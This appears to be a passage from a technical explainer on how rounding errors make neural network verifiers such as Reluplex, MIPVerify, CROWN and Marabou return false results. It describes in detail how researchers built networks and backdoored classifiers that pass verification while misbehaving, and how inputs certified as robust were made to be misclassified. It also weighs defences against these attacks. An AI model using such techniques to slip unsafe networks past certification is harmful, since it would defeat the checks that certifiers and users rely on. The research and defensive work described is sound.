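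The test also takes little compute. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so a forward run takes about 13,000 multiplications, whereas the search may take millions of pivots. Even exact arithmetic is practical at that size. Every floating-point weight is a whole number times a power of two, so a library for exact fractions can evaluate the network without rounding. The result shows whether the input is a counterexample for the real-valued network, but not whether it is one for the deployed network.

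After a failed rerun, the verifier should continue the search or return "unknown", since another input might still violate the property.

Evidence from outside the verifier also supports some counterexamples. Property 8 requires that, under certain conditions, one of the networks either advise "clear of conflict" or keep advising a weak left turn. Reluplex found an input on which this network disagreed with the original table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

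### The dispute over networks 4_2 and 5_3

In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared Reluplex with their own verifier, ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, splits the input region, and rounds outward to keep its bounds valid. They reported that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false because of rounding. For property 2, they excluded networks 4_2 and 5_3 and compared the verifiers on the remaining 34. They explained in a footnote that Reluplex had found incorrect counterexamples on the two excluded networks, and that neither network had a real one.

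A rerun is enough to show that Reluplex's inputs were not counterexamples. The footnote also claims that no counterexample exists. That claim covers infinitely many inputs, so only a verifier could establish it, presumably ReluVal in this case. Outward rounding is a good reason to trust ReluVal more than Reluplex on this point, but ReluVal could also have bugs. Wang and colleagues don't report the false inputs or the size of the errors, so readers can't repeat the rerun from the paper or check that rounding was the cause.

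*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) reports results for property 2 on 36 networks, using an exact analysis and a faster approximate one. The exact analysis found, in nearly seven hours, that the property holds on network 3_3. If it also holds on 4_2 and 5_3, as Wang and colleagues say, at least three networks satisfy it. But Katz and colleagues reported only one UNSAT answer. Assuming that both papers used the same 36 networks, at least two of their 35 SAT answers must have been wrong.

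This fits ReluVal's account, but it doesn't test it, since nobody disputed 3_3. (The approximate analysis failed to prove the property on 3_3, but its bounds were simply too coarse.)

The field's annual competition now retests the disputed queries. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), its ACAS Xu benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists verdicts and running times for individual queries. For query 37, it lists the verdict UNSAT and times of about 1.7 to 19 seconds for six tools. The table identifies queries only by number, so finding property 2 on networks 4_2 and 5_3 requires matching the numbers to the benchmark's files. If several tools with different algorithms agree on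 those two queries, that is much better evidence than ReluVal's verdict alone, although tools can share a mistake.

### Why a small number need not round to zero

Wang and colleagues explain the rounding problem with a neuron whose output lies between 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the precision is 10⁻⁷, they write, the interval becomes [0, 0]. Multiplying by a weight of 1,000 should then give [10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵], but the computer still gets [0, 0].

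Binary32 floating point stores 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, the same bound as for a number near 1. Multiplying the stored value by 1,000 then gives 10⁻⁵, correct to about seven digits. A format with seven digits after the decimal point would instead round 10⁻⁸ to zero.

The small number is lost only if something else happens, such as a program treating everything below 10⁻⁷ as zero or adding the number to a much larger one. For example, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1 in binary32. Neurons add numbers of very different sizes, so the danger Wang and colleagues describe is real, particularly for ReluVal, which uses 32-bit numbers.

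This example doesn't explain Reluplex's errors well, though. Reluplex used binary64, where 1 + 10⁻⁸ keeps about eight digits of the small number, and a single addition would lose it entirely only if the other number were well over a hundred million. The example also produces the wrong kind of error. An interval that has shrunk to [0, 0] would let a verifier falsely prove that the output never exceeds 10⁻⁶, whereas Reluplex's errors were false counterexamples. Error that accumulated over many pivots, or a tolerance in the solver, seems a likelier cause, but the published details aren't enough to determine the cause.

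### Invalid results on pruned networks

Two other verifiers had numerical problems when Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are easier to verify after pruning, which removes neurons or weights that contribute little. The networks classified small images of digits or clothing, and the verifiers had ten minutes to look for an adversarial example within ε = 0.1 of each image.

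MIPVerify returned an array of NaN values for six combinations of network and dataset, all at the heaviest pruning setting. NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point code for an undefined result such as 0/0. MIPVerify's developers confirmed that Gurobi, the underlying solver, could not properly handle the sparse matrices because they were badly conditioned.

An array of NaNs is obviously not a counterexample, but a script that processes the output could still mishandle it, because every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. For example, a script that reports a network as robust unless the margin is less than zero would report it as robust when the margin is NaN.

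The other affected verifier was Marabou, Reluplex's successor, which in some cases stopped immediately and returned UNSAT. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability in both verifiers, but only MIPVerify's developers confirmed it. Marabou's answers are more worrying because some could be false proofs. Of the 19 queries for each network, nine concerned a single image on which an attack had failed. The other ten were searches for a kind of adversarial example that an attack had already found, so an UNSAT answer to any of them would be false. The paper doesn't identify which queries got the immediate answer. It counts all of these answers as timeouts, along with MIPVerify's NaNs, and marks the affected totals with an asterisk.

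These results seem to conflict with those of Tjeng and colleagues, who found their network easier to verify after removing small weights. The training method may explain the difference. Seven of Marabou's eight affected cases, and three of MIPVerify's six, were networks that had gone through the first stage of pruning but still had all their neurons. That stage pushes a scaling factor for each unneeded neuron towards zero. These factors are then multiplied into the weights, which could leave whole rows of tiny weights next to ordinary ones. Solvers handle such bad scaling poorly. Setting tiny weights to exactly zero, as Tjeng and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

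Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex, with its own linear programming engine in place of GLPK. It still searches in floating point. Its SAT answers are as easy to check as those of Reluplex, by rerunning the network on the counterexample. For UNSAT answers, it can now produce a proof that a separate program can check.

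## MIPVerify: a network on which three solvers miss every counterexample

The errors in Reluplex and Marabou were accidental, and the best-documented ones were false counterexamples, which can be detected by running the network on them. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network of a few neurons designed to cause a worse error, a missed counterexample. MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, reports that this network has no counterexamples, although half of all valid inputs are counterexamples.

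They were concerned about certification. If an authority someday requires a verifier's approval before a network can be used, some developers will have a motive to get an unsafe network approved. Those developers can choose weights that cause rounding errors that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce.

### A network that depends on a single 1

The network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and three ReLUs in a row:

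A = max(0, x − 0.5)

B = max(0, 1 − 3A)

C = max(0, wB − w + 1)

Here w is a large number such as 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶). The term −w comes from an extra neuron that always outputs 1 and feeds into C with weight −w, so C's bias is 1. If C had a single bias of 1 − w instead, binary64 would round it to −w, and the 1 would be lost before the network runs. The two outputs are C and max(0, 1 − 2C). The network picks the first label if the first output is at least as large as the second, and otherwise the second label.

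Two inputs are enough to show what the network does, and what happens to it if the 1 gets lost:

| x | A | B | Exact C | Exact outputs | C without the 1 | Outputs without the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |

At x = 0.25, the two large terms cancel and leave C = 1, so the network picks the first label. At x = 0.75, the input to C is −0.75w + 1, a large negative number, so C = 0 and the network picks the second label. Without the 1, both inputs get the second label.

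C equals 1 for every x up to 0.5 and then falls to 0 within a distance of 1/(3w), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Binary64 numbers just above 0.5 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so none falls inside the transition, and C is in effect a switch that is on in the lower half of the range and off in the upper half.

Whether the 1 survives depends on the order of addition. A program can add the three terms of C in three ways when B = 1:

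- (w − w) + 1 gives 1, the correct result.
- (w + 1) − w gives 0. Just above 2⁵⁴, neighbouring binary64 numbers are 4 apart, so w + 1 rounds back to w.
- (1 − w) + w also gives 0. Just below 2⁵⁴ the gap is 2, so 1 − w lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie goes to −w.

With w = 2⁵³, the last of these sums would still be correct, because whole numbers up to 2⁵³ can be represented exactly. At 2⁵⁴, any program that adds the 1 before the large terms cancel will round it away. Zombori and colleagues therefore chose values of 2⁵⁴ or more, noting that smaller ones do not guarantee the error.

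Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network adds the bias last, which is the first of the three orders. The deployed network therefore gives the same labels as the real-valued network, and a verifier that loses the 1 is wrong about both. The developer can choose this order because only the network's structure is submitted for verification, not the details of its execution. They conjecture that an attacker could exploit any other fixed order in a similar way.

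### The test with three solvers

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any valid input within a distance of 1 of x = 0.75 gets a different label from x = 0.75. A distance of 1 covers the whole input range, so any x up to 0.5 is a counterexample and the correct answer is SAT. They drew 500 random values between −15 and −2 for the weight that is −3 above, and combined each with the 17 powers of two from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. They ran all 8,500 combinations with each of the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK.

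Every run returned UNSAT, and every one of these proofs is false. The tolerance errors discussed earlier can flip the verdict when the true margin is something like −10⁻⁷, but here the margin is −1 on every violating input. Half of the inputs are counterexamples, so a test on ten random inputs would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding none.

The experiment doesn't show exactly where the 1 disappears. Zombori and colleagues attribute the error to the solvers, whose order of operations depends on many heuristics, often proprietary, and is hard to control from outside. The 1 could plausibly be lost in the computation of bounds. When MIPVerify computes an upper bound of zero or less for a ReLU's input, it replaces that ReLU with the constant 0. The true upper bound for C is w − w + 1 = 1. If rounding turns this into 0, MIPVerify replaces C with 0, which removes every counterexample before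 the search begins.

Scaling could cause a similar problem. If a solver divides the constraint for C by 2⁵⁴, the 1 becomes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below the tightest tolerance that Gurobi or HiGHS offers. This makes an unreliable answer likely but, unlike a wrong bound on C, doesn't explain why the answer was UNSAT every time.

The coefficients in this problem span sixteen orders of magnitude, and Gurobi advises users to keep them within six, so one could reasonably argue that nobody should give the solvers such a problem. But MIPVerify accepted the network and returned a definite verdict when it should have returned "unknown". A user who relies on that verdict has no reason to check the coefficients.

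Zombori and colleagues showed that an inspector can't rely on rejecting networks with weights of 10¹⁶, which no normal network has, because the same component can be built without any extremely large weight. MIPVerify still returned UNSAT with all three solvers in every test where w was above 2⁵⁴. At exactly 2⁵⁴, all three solvers were wrong on 92.3% to 98.7% of the networks, depending on the settings. At least one solver found a counterexample in the rest, so comparing solvers would have exposed only those few networks.

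### A digit classifier with a 100% error rate

A one-input network is of no practical use, so Zombori and colleagues also placed the component inside a real classifier as a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's behaviour when a particular pattern appears in the input. They started from a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tjeng and colleagues had already used this classifier to evaluate MIPVerify and found an adversarial error of 4.38%. For that share of the test images, the classifier mislabels either the original or some image within 0.1 of it per pixel.

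In the altered classifier, the trigger pattern shifts the predicted digit by one, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The component could have triggered any other behaviour instead. Every test image is within 0.05 of an image that contains the pattern, which is well inside the permitted 0.1. An attacker can therefore make the altered classifier misclassify any test image that the original classifies correctly, and its true adversarial error is 100%.

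MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. The test set has 10,000 images, so that is more than 9,500 false proofs.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because none of the ordinary test images contains the pattern. The altered classifier labels 98.11% of them correctly, the same percentage as the original.

Adversarial attacks found counterexamples that the verifier missed. Zombori and colleagues tried two attacks. PGD, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, succeeded on more than 30% of the images. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a random point, succeeded on more than 90%. Each success is a counterexample, so either rate is incompatible with an adversarial error of 4.38%. Running an attack alongside the verifier takes little computation and would have been enough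 to show that something was wrong. However, a more complicated trigger pattern reduced both attacks' success rates to their levels on the original classifier, below 3%. An attack is therefore a good way to catch a false proof, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust if somebody designed the network to defeat it.

### The same networks in other verifiers

An appendix to the paper reports tests on four other verifiers. Zombori and colleagues call these results preliminary and say the tests were not meant to be thorough or systematic. They ran each public program without tuning and changed only what was needed for it to accept their networks.

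| Verifier | Small network | Altered digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct in every setting tried | Could not process it |
| Neurify | Wrong when the allowed distance exceeded about 0.85 | "Safe" on all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Correct at first, wrong after a small change to the network | "Safe" on 180 of 980 images, "unknown" on 800 |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | "Safe" on 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

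Every "safe" in the last column is a false proof.

ReluVal, the interval-based verifier from the dispute over Reluplex's counterexamples, found the counterexamples here, which fits its policy of rounding outward. But Zombori and colleagues read its code and found that it widens intervals by a fixed constant instead of an amount that depends on the size of the numbers. A fixed constant can cover the rounding error on numbers near 1 and still be far too small near 10¹⁶. ReluVal also doesn't account for rounding in the coefficients of its linear expressions. Zombori and colleagues think someone could probably design a network to defeat it.

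Neurify, ReluVal's successor, also solves linear programs. Its score on the digit classifier appears to be the worst in the table, but it is also the hardest to interpret because some of its computed bounds were infinite or NaN. Zombori and colleagues suspect that a programming error may have contributed. On the original classifier, Neurify stopped with an error on some images and never finished on others, but its answers were correct when it did finish.

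nnenum tracks the exact sets of values that a network can produce, and its developers deliberately accepted ordinary rounding for the sake of speed. It handled the small network correctly with an allowed distance of 0.1. Zombori and colleagues then added a neuron so that C is 1 only between 0.475 and 0.5, and asked about inputs within 0.1 of x = 0.55. nnenum answered "safe", although that region contains the whole violating interval. On the digit classifier it never found a violation, and it gave up on most images after the time limit of one minute.

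Of the three verifiers that could process the digit classifier, RefinePoly made the fewest errors on it. It combines DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation, with a MILP solver that settles cases where the bounds are too loose. DeepPoly's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but that claim doesn't cover the solver. Tsao and Talbot wrote more generally in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) that tools that round their bounds carefully typically call MILP solvers to become complete, and may lose floating-point soundness by doing so. RefinePoly reported 928 of the 980 images as safe on the original classifier and only 33 on the altered one, so the added component usually left it unable to reach a verdict. Zombori and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the tool's published results on ordinary networks, which makes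 the count of 33 less certain.

The table is evidence that the problem isn't limited to MIPVerify, but it can't be used to rank the tools, because the settings differed and nobody adapted the network to ReluVal or RefinePoly.

### Adding noise to the weights

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues also propose changing every parameter of the network by a tiny random amount before verifying it. In their recommended setting, each weight and bias moves up or down by at most one part in 10⁹. Such a change hardly affects a normal network, because training already makes it robust to small variations in its weights.

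The component is far more sensitive to small changes in its weights. With w = 2⁵⁴, one part in 10⁹ is about 18 million, and the two large weights that feed C now change independently. If the first grows by 4 parts in 10¹⁰ and the second by 1 part in 10¹⁰, they no longer cancel when B = 1, and C's input is about 5.4 million plus 1. C then stays positive even if the 1 is lost, so the network still picks the first label for x up to 0.5, and the verifier can detect this.

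If the second weight grows more than the first, C's input is about −5.4 million instead. C is then 0 everywhere, so the component is permanently off. The verifier correctly finds no violation, because the noisy network gives every input the same label. The noise is symmetric, so each outcome has a probability of almost exactly one half, and a single draw exposes the component only about half the time. C's input could still land between 0 and 1, where rounding matters, but the chance is negligible when the noise is in the millions.

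For the small networks, the experiments bore this out. Among the draws that left the component working, MIPVerify with Gurobi found the true behaviour in every case. On the digit classifiers the results were less clean:

| Largest relative change | Accuracy, original | Adversarial error reported, original | Accuracy, altered | Altered classifier: images on which MIPVerify exposed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
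| 10⁻³ | 98.10% | 4.37% | 97.25% | 75.85% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 98.11% | 4.38% | 98.11% | 91.03% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.11% | 4.38% | 98.11% | 98.3% |

The accuracies are averages over ten noisy copies. The last column gives the share of test images for which MIPVerify found a counterexample in a single noisy copy per row, which Zombori and colleagues selected because the backdoor still worked in it. It therefore doesn't measure the chance of catching an altered network. Any of the three figures is enough to raise an alarm, since a certifier who expected 4% and got 76% would certainly investigate. But every image still had a counterexample in these copies, so even in the best row MIPVerify missed it for 1.7% of images, or about 170. The paper doesn't explain these misses or why less noise gave better detection. With only one copy per row, that trend could be chance.

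Half of the noise draws switch the component off, and a certifier can deal with this in two ways. One is to repeat the verification with fresh noise. After ten independent draws, the chance that the component was off every time is about 1 in 1,000, but repeating the verification multiplies a computation that is already heavy on a large network. The other is to approve the noisy network and require the developer to deploy that one, so that if the noise switched the component off, it is also off in the deployed network.

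The noise must be small enough to preserve the network's normal behaviour, and large enough that its product with w is far greater than 1. Noise of one part in 10⁹ meets both conditions for binary64 and weights of 2⁵⁴. In binary32 it would usually have no effect, because that format stores numbers only to within about 6 parts in 10⁸, so most weights would round back to their old values. A verifier that runs in 32-bit arithmetic would need considerably more noise.

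Even well-chosen noise defends against only one construction. It works because the component relies on two large terms cancelling exactly. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible, and an attacker who knows about the noise can look for one that still works. The noise also does not prevent the false proofs that a solver's ordinary tolerances can cause on networks that were not designed to deceive the verifier.

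Using higher precision in the solver than in the network would probably defeat this particular component. Zombori and colleagues reject it as a general remedy because an attacker could build a network that misbehaves only when the deployed program makes a rounding error that the more precise solver avoids.

### Later work on the weakness

The published experiments used Gurobi 9.0.2, CPLEX 12.10, GLPK 4.64 and MIPVerify 0.2.3, all released in 2020 or earlier. The solvers have changed since then, and MIPVerify's documentation now recommends Gurobi or HiGHS, but HiGHS was not among the solvers tested. The results therefore don't show how a current installation would behave on the same network. Zombori and colleagues released their code, so checking this would take little effort. A correct answer from a newer version would be only mildly reassuring, though, because a different order of operations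 inside the solver could produce it without a real fix.

The same group in Szeged has made the most direct attempts at a repair. In a Hungarian conference abstract, *Neuronhálok serülékenysége és robosztusságának vizsgálatára használt eljárás fejlesztése*, Bánhelyi (2024) announced techniques that deal with MIPVerify's numerical weaknesses without making it less efficient, but gave no measurements.

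Zombori's doctoral thesis, *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods* (2025), discusses the problem at greater length. He separates the errors that a verifier makes while writing the MILP from those that the solver makes while solving it, and suggests changes to address the different sources, such as including the constraints' rounding errors in the model. He describes these changes as heuristic improvements that could make the vulnerable verifiers more reliable, which is a weaker claim than soundness. He also lists methods that are rigorous or at least more resilient, including branch and bound with interval arithmetic and MILP solvers that compute with exact fractions, but writes that their complexity hinders their use on networks of practical size.

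## MIPVerify and CROWN: inputs declared robust that real software misclassifies

Zombori and colleagues obtained false proofs by building a network to defeat the verifier. An ordinary network can also produce false proofs if someone chooses the input carefully. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two image classifiers and searched for images that MIPVerify declared robust, even though the same classifier, run in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, gave a different label to another image within the permitted distance. A longer version with the same title, presented at the Static Analysis Symposium (Jia and Rinard, 2021), adds an attack on CROWN, the bound-propagation method.

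### Why barely robust inputs exist

The worst-case margin of an image x, written m(x) here, is the smallest margin among all valid images within ε of x. The image is robust exactly when m(x) is positive. For most images, m(x) is far from zero. But Jia and Rinard's Proposition 1 is essentially that if a continuous network is robust at one input and not at another, then for any η > 0, however small, some input has a worst-case margin between 0 and η.

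The proof relies on the worst-case margin being continuous in x. Moving x a tiny distance moves the region around it by the same distance, so every image in the new region is very close to one in the old region. Because the network is continuous, the margins and their minimum hardly change. Along a path from the robust input to the other one, the worst-case margin of the robust input's label starts out positive and ends at zero or below. By the intermediate value theorem, it takes every value in between, including values smaller than η.

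A complete verifier has to declare such an input robust, because it is robust in real arithmetic. The deployed network may still misclassify it because of rounding error. Suppose two outputs are both near 5 and their true difference is 10⁻⁷. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computed margin is either 0 or almost five times too large in magnitude, and its sign depends on how the last few operations round.

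### Finding a barely verified image

Jia and Rinard started with a test image that MIPVerify had verified and dimmed it by multiplying all its pixels by a factor α. They looked for an α at which the image was still verified, but dimming it by a further 10⁻⁷ would make verification fail. Binary search would have found this α quickly with an ideal solver, but the real solver often became extremely slow near the boundary. When it exceeded the time limit, they divided the remaining range into 16 parts and tried those. The dimmed image still looked ordinary.

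Jia and Rinard then need the image in the surrounding region that comes closest to violating the property. They use a binary search on the margin, which they found more reliable than having the solver minimise the margin directly, because of the solver's numerical errors. The search narrows down two thresholds less than 10⁻⁷ apart. The solver proves that every margin exceeds the lower threshold and returns an image whose margin is below the upper one.

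In the last step, Jia and Rinard randomly change the pixels of the returned image by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, run the deployed program, and keep any change that lowers the computed margin. They work on one small patch at a time, because the errors tend to cancel if too many pixels change at once. Changes this small barely affect the true margin. They mainly change the rounding errors, until one set of errors pushes the computed margin below zero.

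An attack counted as successful only if the computed margin was strictly negative, which excluded ties, and the final image was inside the permitted region. The distance between two images is easy to check because it takes one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so error does not accumulate as it does in the network's outputs. Jia and Rinard also required the image to pass the distance check in binary64, the format Gurobi uses. This rules out false counterexamples like the one described earlier, whose input lay a millionth outside its range.

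### Results on five implementations

The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Both networks had two convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, and two fully connected layers. Jia and Rinard trained them with adversarial examples and with a penalty that speeds up verification by making ReLUs less likely to switch state. MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 and for 44.73% of the CIFAR10 images at ε = 2/255.

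Jia and Rinard drew 32 verified images at random from each collection. They attacked each image on five implementations available through PyTorch, all of which pass values between layers in binary32. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The last two columns below come from a variant in which they also adjusted one bias of the network.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) | MNIST, bias adjusted | CIFAR10, bias adjusted |
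|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Processor, default convolution | 3 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Graphics card, ordinary convolution | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Graphics card, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 | 17 | 26 |

The verifier's slowness limited these numbers. Within 360 seconds per solver call, the search produced a nearly violating image for only 18 of the MNIST images and 26 of the CIFAR10 images. Winograd convolution therefore failed on 25 of the 26 CIFAR10 images available to attack. Timeouts also left some images further from the boundary than intended. In the variant, Jia and Rinard lowered the bias of the original label just enough to bring the image close to the boundary while keeping the network verifiably robust there. Successes rose from 82 to 115, and the modified networks still had a test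 accuracy of at least 97.83% on MNIST and 58.74% on CIFAR10.

The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed program initially computed a margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the margin was already negative, so the solver's nearly violating image was a counterexample without any random changes. The largest initial margin from which the attack succeeded was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Jia and Rinard adjusted every image until it was as close to the boundary as the solver could get it. The 82 successes measure how often that was close enough, and do not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false.

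The experiment also does not show whether MIPVerify or PyTorch made the error. In some cases MIPVerify may have been right about the real-valued network, and rounding in PyTorch changed the label. In others the true worst-case margin may have been slightly negative, and the solver missed it. Rounding in PyTorch clearly matters, because the same image with the same verdict often failed on one implementation and not on another. Running the network on the adversarial images in exact arithmetic could separate the two explanations. If the exact margin is negative, MIPVerify's proof is false even for the real-valued network. Jia's public code repository, *realadv*, contains the trained weights, attack logs and adversarial images needed for this test.

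### Why Winograd convolution fails most often

An ordinary convolution multiplies each filter weight by the pixel under it and adds the products. Winograd's method saves multiplications by first combining pixels with each other and weights with each other. For a filter with weights g₀, g₁, g₂ and four neighbouring pixels d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃, the direct method needs six multiplications to compute two outputs. Winograd's needs four:

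p = (d₀ − d₂)g₀

q = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

r = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

t = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are p + q + r and q − r − t. Expanding p + q + r gives the required d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂, but only because −d₂g₀ in p cancels d₂g₀ in q + r, and the direct method never computes those two terms.

Such cancellation can lose small numbers. For example, a filter with weights 1, 0, 0 copies the first pixel. If the first three pixels are 10⁻⁸, 0 and 1, the direct method gives 10⁻⁸. In binary32, however, Winograd's method gives 0, because d₀ − d₂ rounds to −1 while q and r are each ½.

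Larger versions of Winograd convolution save more multiplications but lose more accuracy. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) proves a worst-case error bound that grows exponentially with the size of the convolution. Choosing better constants for the formulas reduces the error. *Winograd Convolution for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports 22% to 63% less error in complete networks with its chosen constants, though the method remains inexact.

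Jia and Rinard measured the effect on their MNIST network by changing a single pixel by up to a millionth. The outputs varied irregularly with every implementation, but about a hundred times more with Winograd convolution. With Winograd convolution, the attack can therefore work on a barely robust image that is slightly farther from the boundary.

Users may not know which implementation they are running. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), machine learning frameworks may time several implementations just before running a network and pick the fastest for the hardware and input shape. A proof that holds for one of the five implementations may then no longer apply if the user changes graphics cards.

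### CROWN's slack, and a network that removes it

Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the dimmed, barely robust versions, all of which MIPVerify had declared robust.

CROWN did better because its lower bound on the worst-case margin is usually somewhat too low. If the bound is 0.01 too low, CROWN proves robustness only for images whose true worst-case margin exceeds 0.01, and rounding errors of 10⁻⁶ are too small to make that margin negative. The low bound also left CROWN unable to determine whether three of the original images were robust.

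But the slack comes from the way CROWN approximates ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and has nothing to do with rounding. If every ReLU stays in one state throughout the region, the network is linear there, CROWN's bounds are exact, and the slack is gone. Jia and Rinard built a small network to exploit this. It takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through one convolutional layer and two layers of 16 neurons. Its weights are random, and the biases are large enough to keep all of these ReLUs active. They feed a single neuron,

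u = max(0, W·h + b),

where h holds the outputs of the previous layer. The bias b is minus the largest value that W·h can reach in the region, so the input to u can get as high as 0 but never above it. The network's two outputs are u and the constant 10⁻⁷. Since u is always 0, the second label always wins, by a margin of 10⁻⁷.

CROWN proves this and declares the network robust. Like most verifiers, it merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer, because fewer nonlinear steps make the problem faster to solve. Multiplying an input by one matrix and then another gives the same result in real arithmetic as multiplying it by their product, but the two calculations round differently in floating point. The deployed program uses the unmerged layers.

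Suppose W·h can reach 10. Neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart there, so an upward error of one step leaves u at about 10⁻⁶ after the bias is added. This is ten times the rival output, so the network chooses the first label. Jia and Rinard started from the corner of the region where W·h is largest, applied their random changes, and found adversarial images for all five implementations. CROWN's claim may still be correct for the real-valued network, which was designed never to activate u, but it is false for all five implementations.

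*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether slack protects another kind of incomplete method. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at x exceeds the constant times ε, no input within ε can have a different label. The constant has to hold for the whole input space, so the method is conservative. The certifier that Murray attacked calculates in exact arithmetic, so any failure must come from rounding in the deployed network.

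Murray found failures on all three ordinary networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the usual radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. Murray produced failures at the usual radii only by tampering with the networks. For the MNIST network, this meant adding a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing and leaves the Lipschitz constant the same, but in binary32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the deployed network labels differently. With similar changes, Murray refuted 2.5% of the certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 7.9% for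 one trained on CIFAR10.

### Adding a safety margin

If slack protects CROWN most of the time, users could deliberately add some to MIPVerify. They could verify robustness for ε = 0.1 but claim it only for ε = 0.09999, or require a worst-case margin of at least 0.001 instead of any margin above zero.

This is sensible on an ordinary network. The hardest of the 82 successes started from a computed margin of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a required margin of 0.001 would probably have excluded all the barely robust images. Even if an attacker searched for images just above the new threshold, their true margin would be about 0.001, too large for errors of 10⁻⁶ to reverse.

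Shrinking ε is less dependable, because the benefit depends on how steeply the margin falls towards the edge of the region. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes the margin at a rate of 0.1 per unit, reducing ε by 10⁻⁵ raises the worst-case margin by about 8 × 10⁻⁴. If the network is flat near the edge, the worst-case margin does not change.

However, neither measure is a guarantee, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the allowance. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can rescale the scores. Their network for CROWN has a suspiciously small margin of 10⁻⁷, but one more layer can multiply both outputs by 10⁷ and limit them to the range from −2 to 2. The correct outputs are then 0 and 1, so the network passes even a required margin of 0.5. With the rounding error from the example above, the outputs are 2 and 1. An attacker could avoid the conspicuous constant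 10⁷ by using a chain of layers that each multiply by 10.

Both measures also fail on the small network of Zombori and colleagues. Its counterexamples have a margin of −1 and start at a distance of 0.25, so reducing the claimed distance from 1 to 0.99999 does not rule them out.

The required allowance also depends on the size of the numbers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied linear classifiers, whose largest safe radius has the exact formula

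R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

with weights w and bias b. They considered subtracting a small constant from R and report that attacks within R − 0.1 are still possible. In one of their examples, each input is 3.3 × 10⁹, each weight is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, and b is 3.3 × 10⁹. With 1,000 inputs, R is about 3 × 10¹⁶. Neighbouring binary64 numbers of that size are 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 leaves the computed radius unchanged, while the rounding error in R can reach about 1,000. No image has pixels in the billions, and for one digit image the error was only in the 13th decimal place. But a constant that is generous for one problem can be useless for another.

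The allowance can give a guarantee only if it comes from a proven bound on the total error in both the verifier's calculations and the deployed program's. Jia and Rinard call proving such a bound extremely challenging. An exact solver would remove only part of the error, since the rest of the verifier and the deployed network would have to be exact too. Jia and Rinard also doubt that an exact solver would be fast enough. They also suggest quantised networks, whose values are multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest multiple can remove the error entirely.

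### How much borderline failures matter

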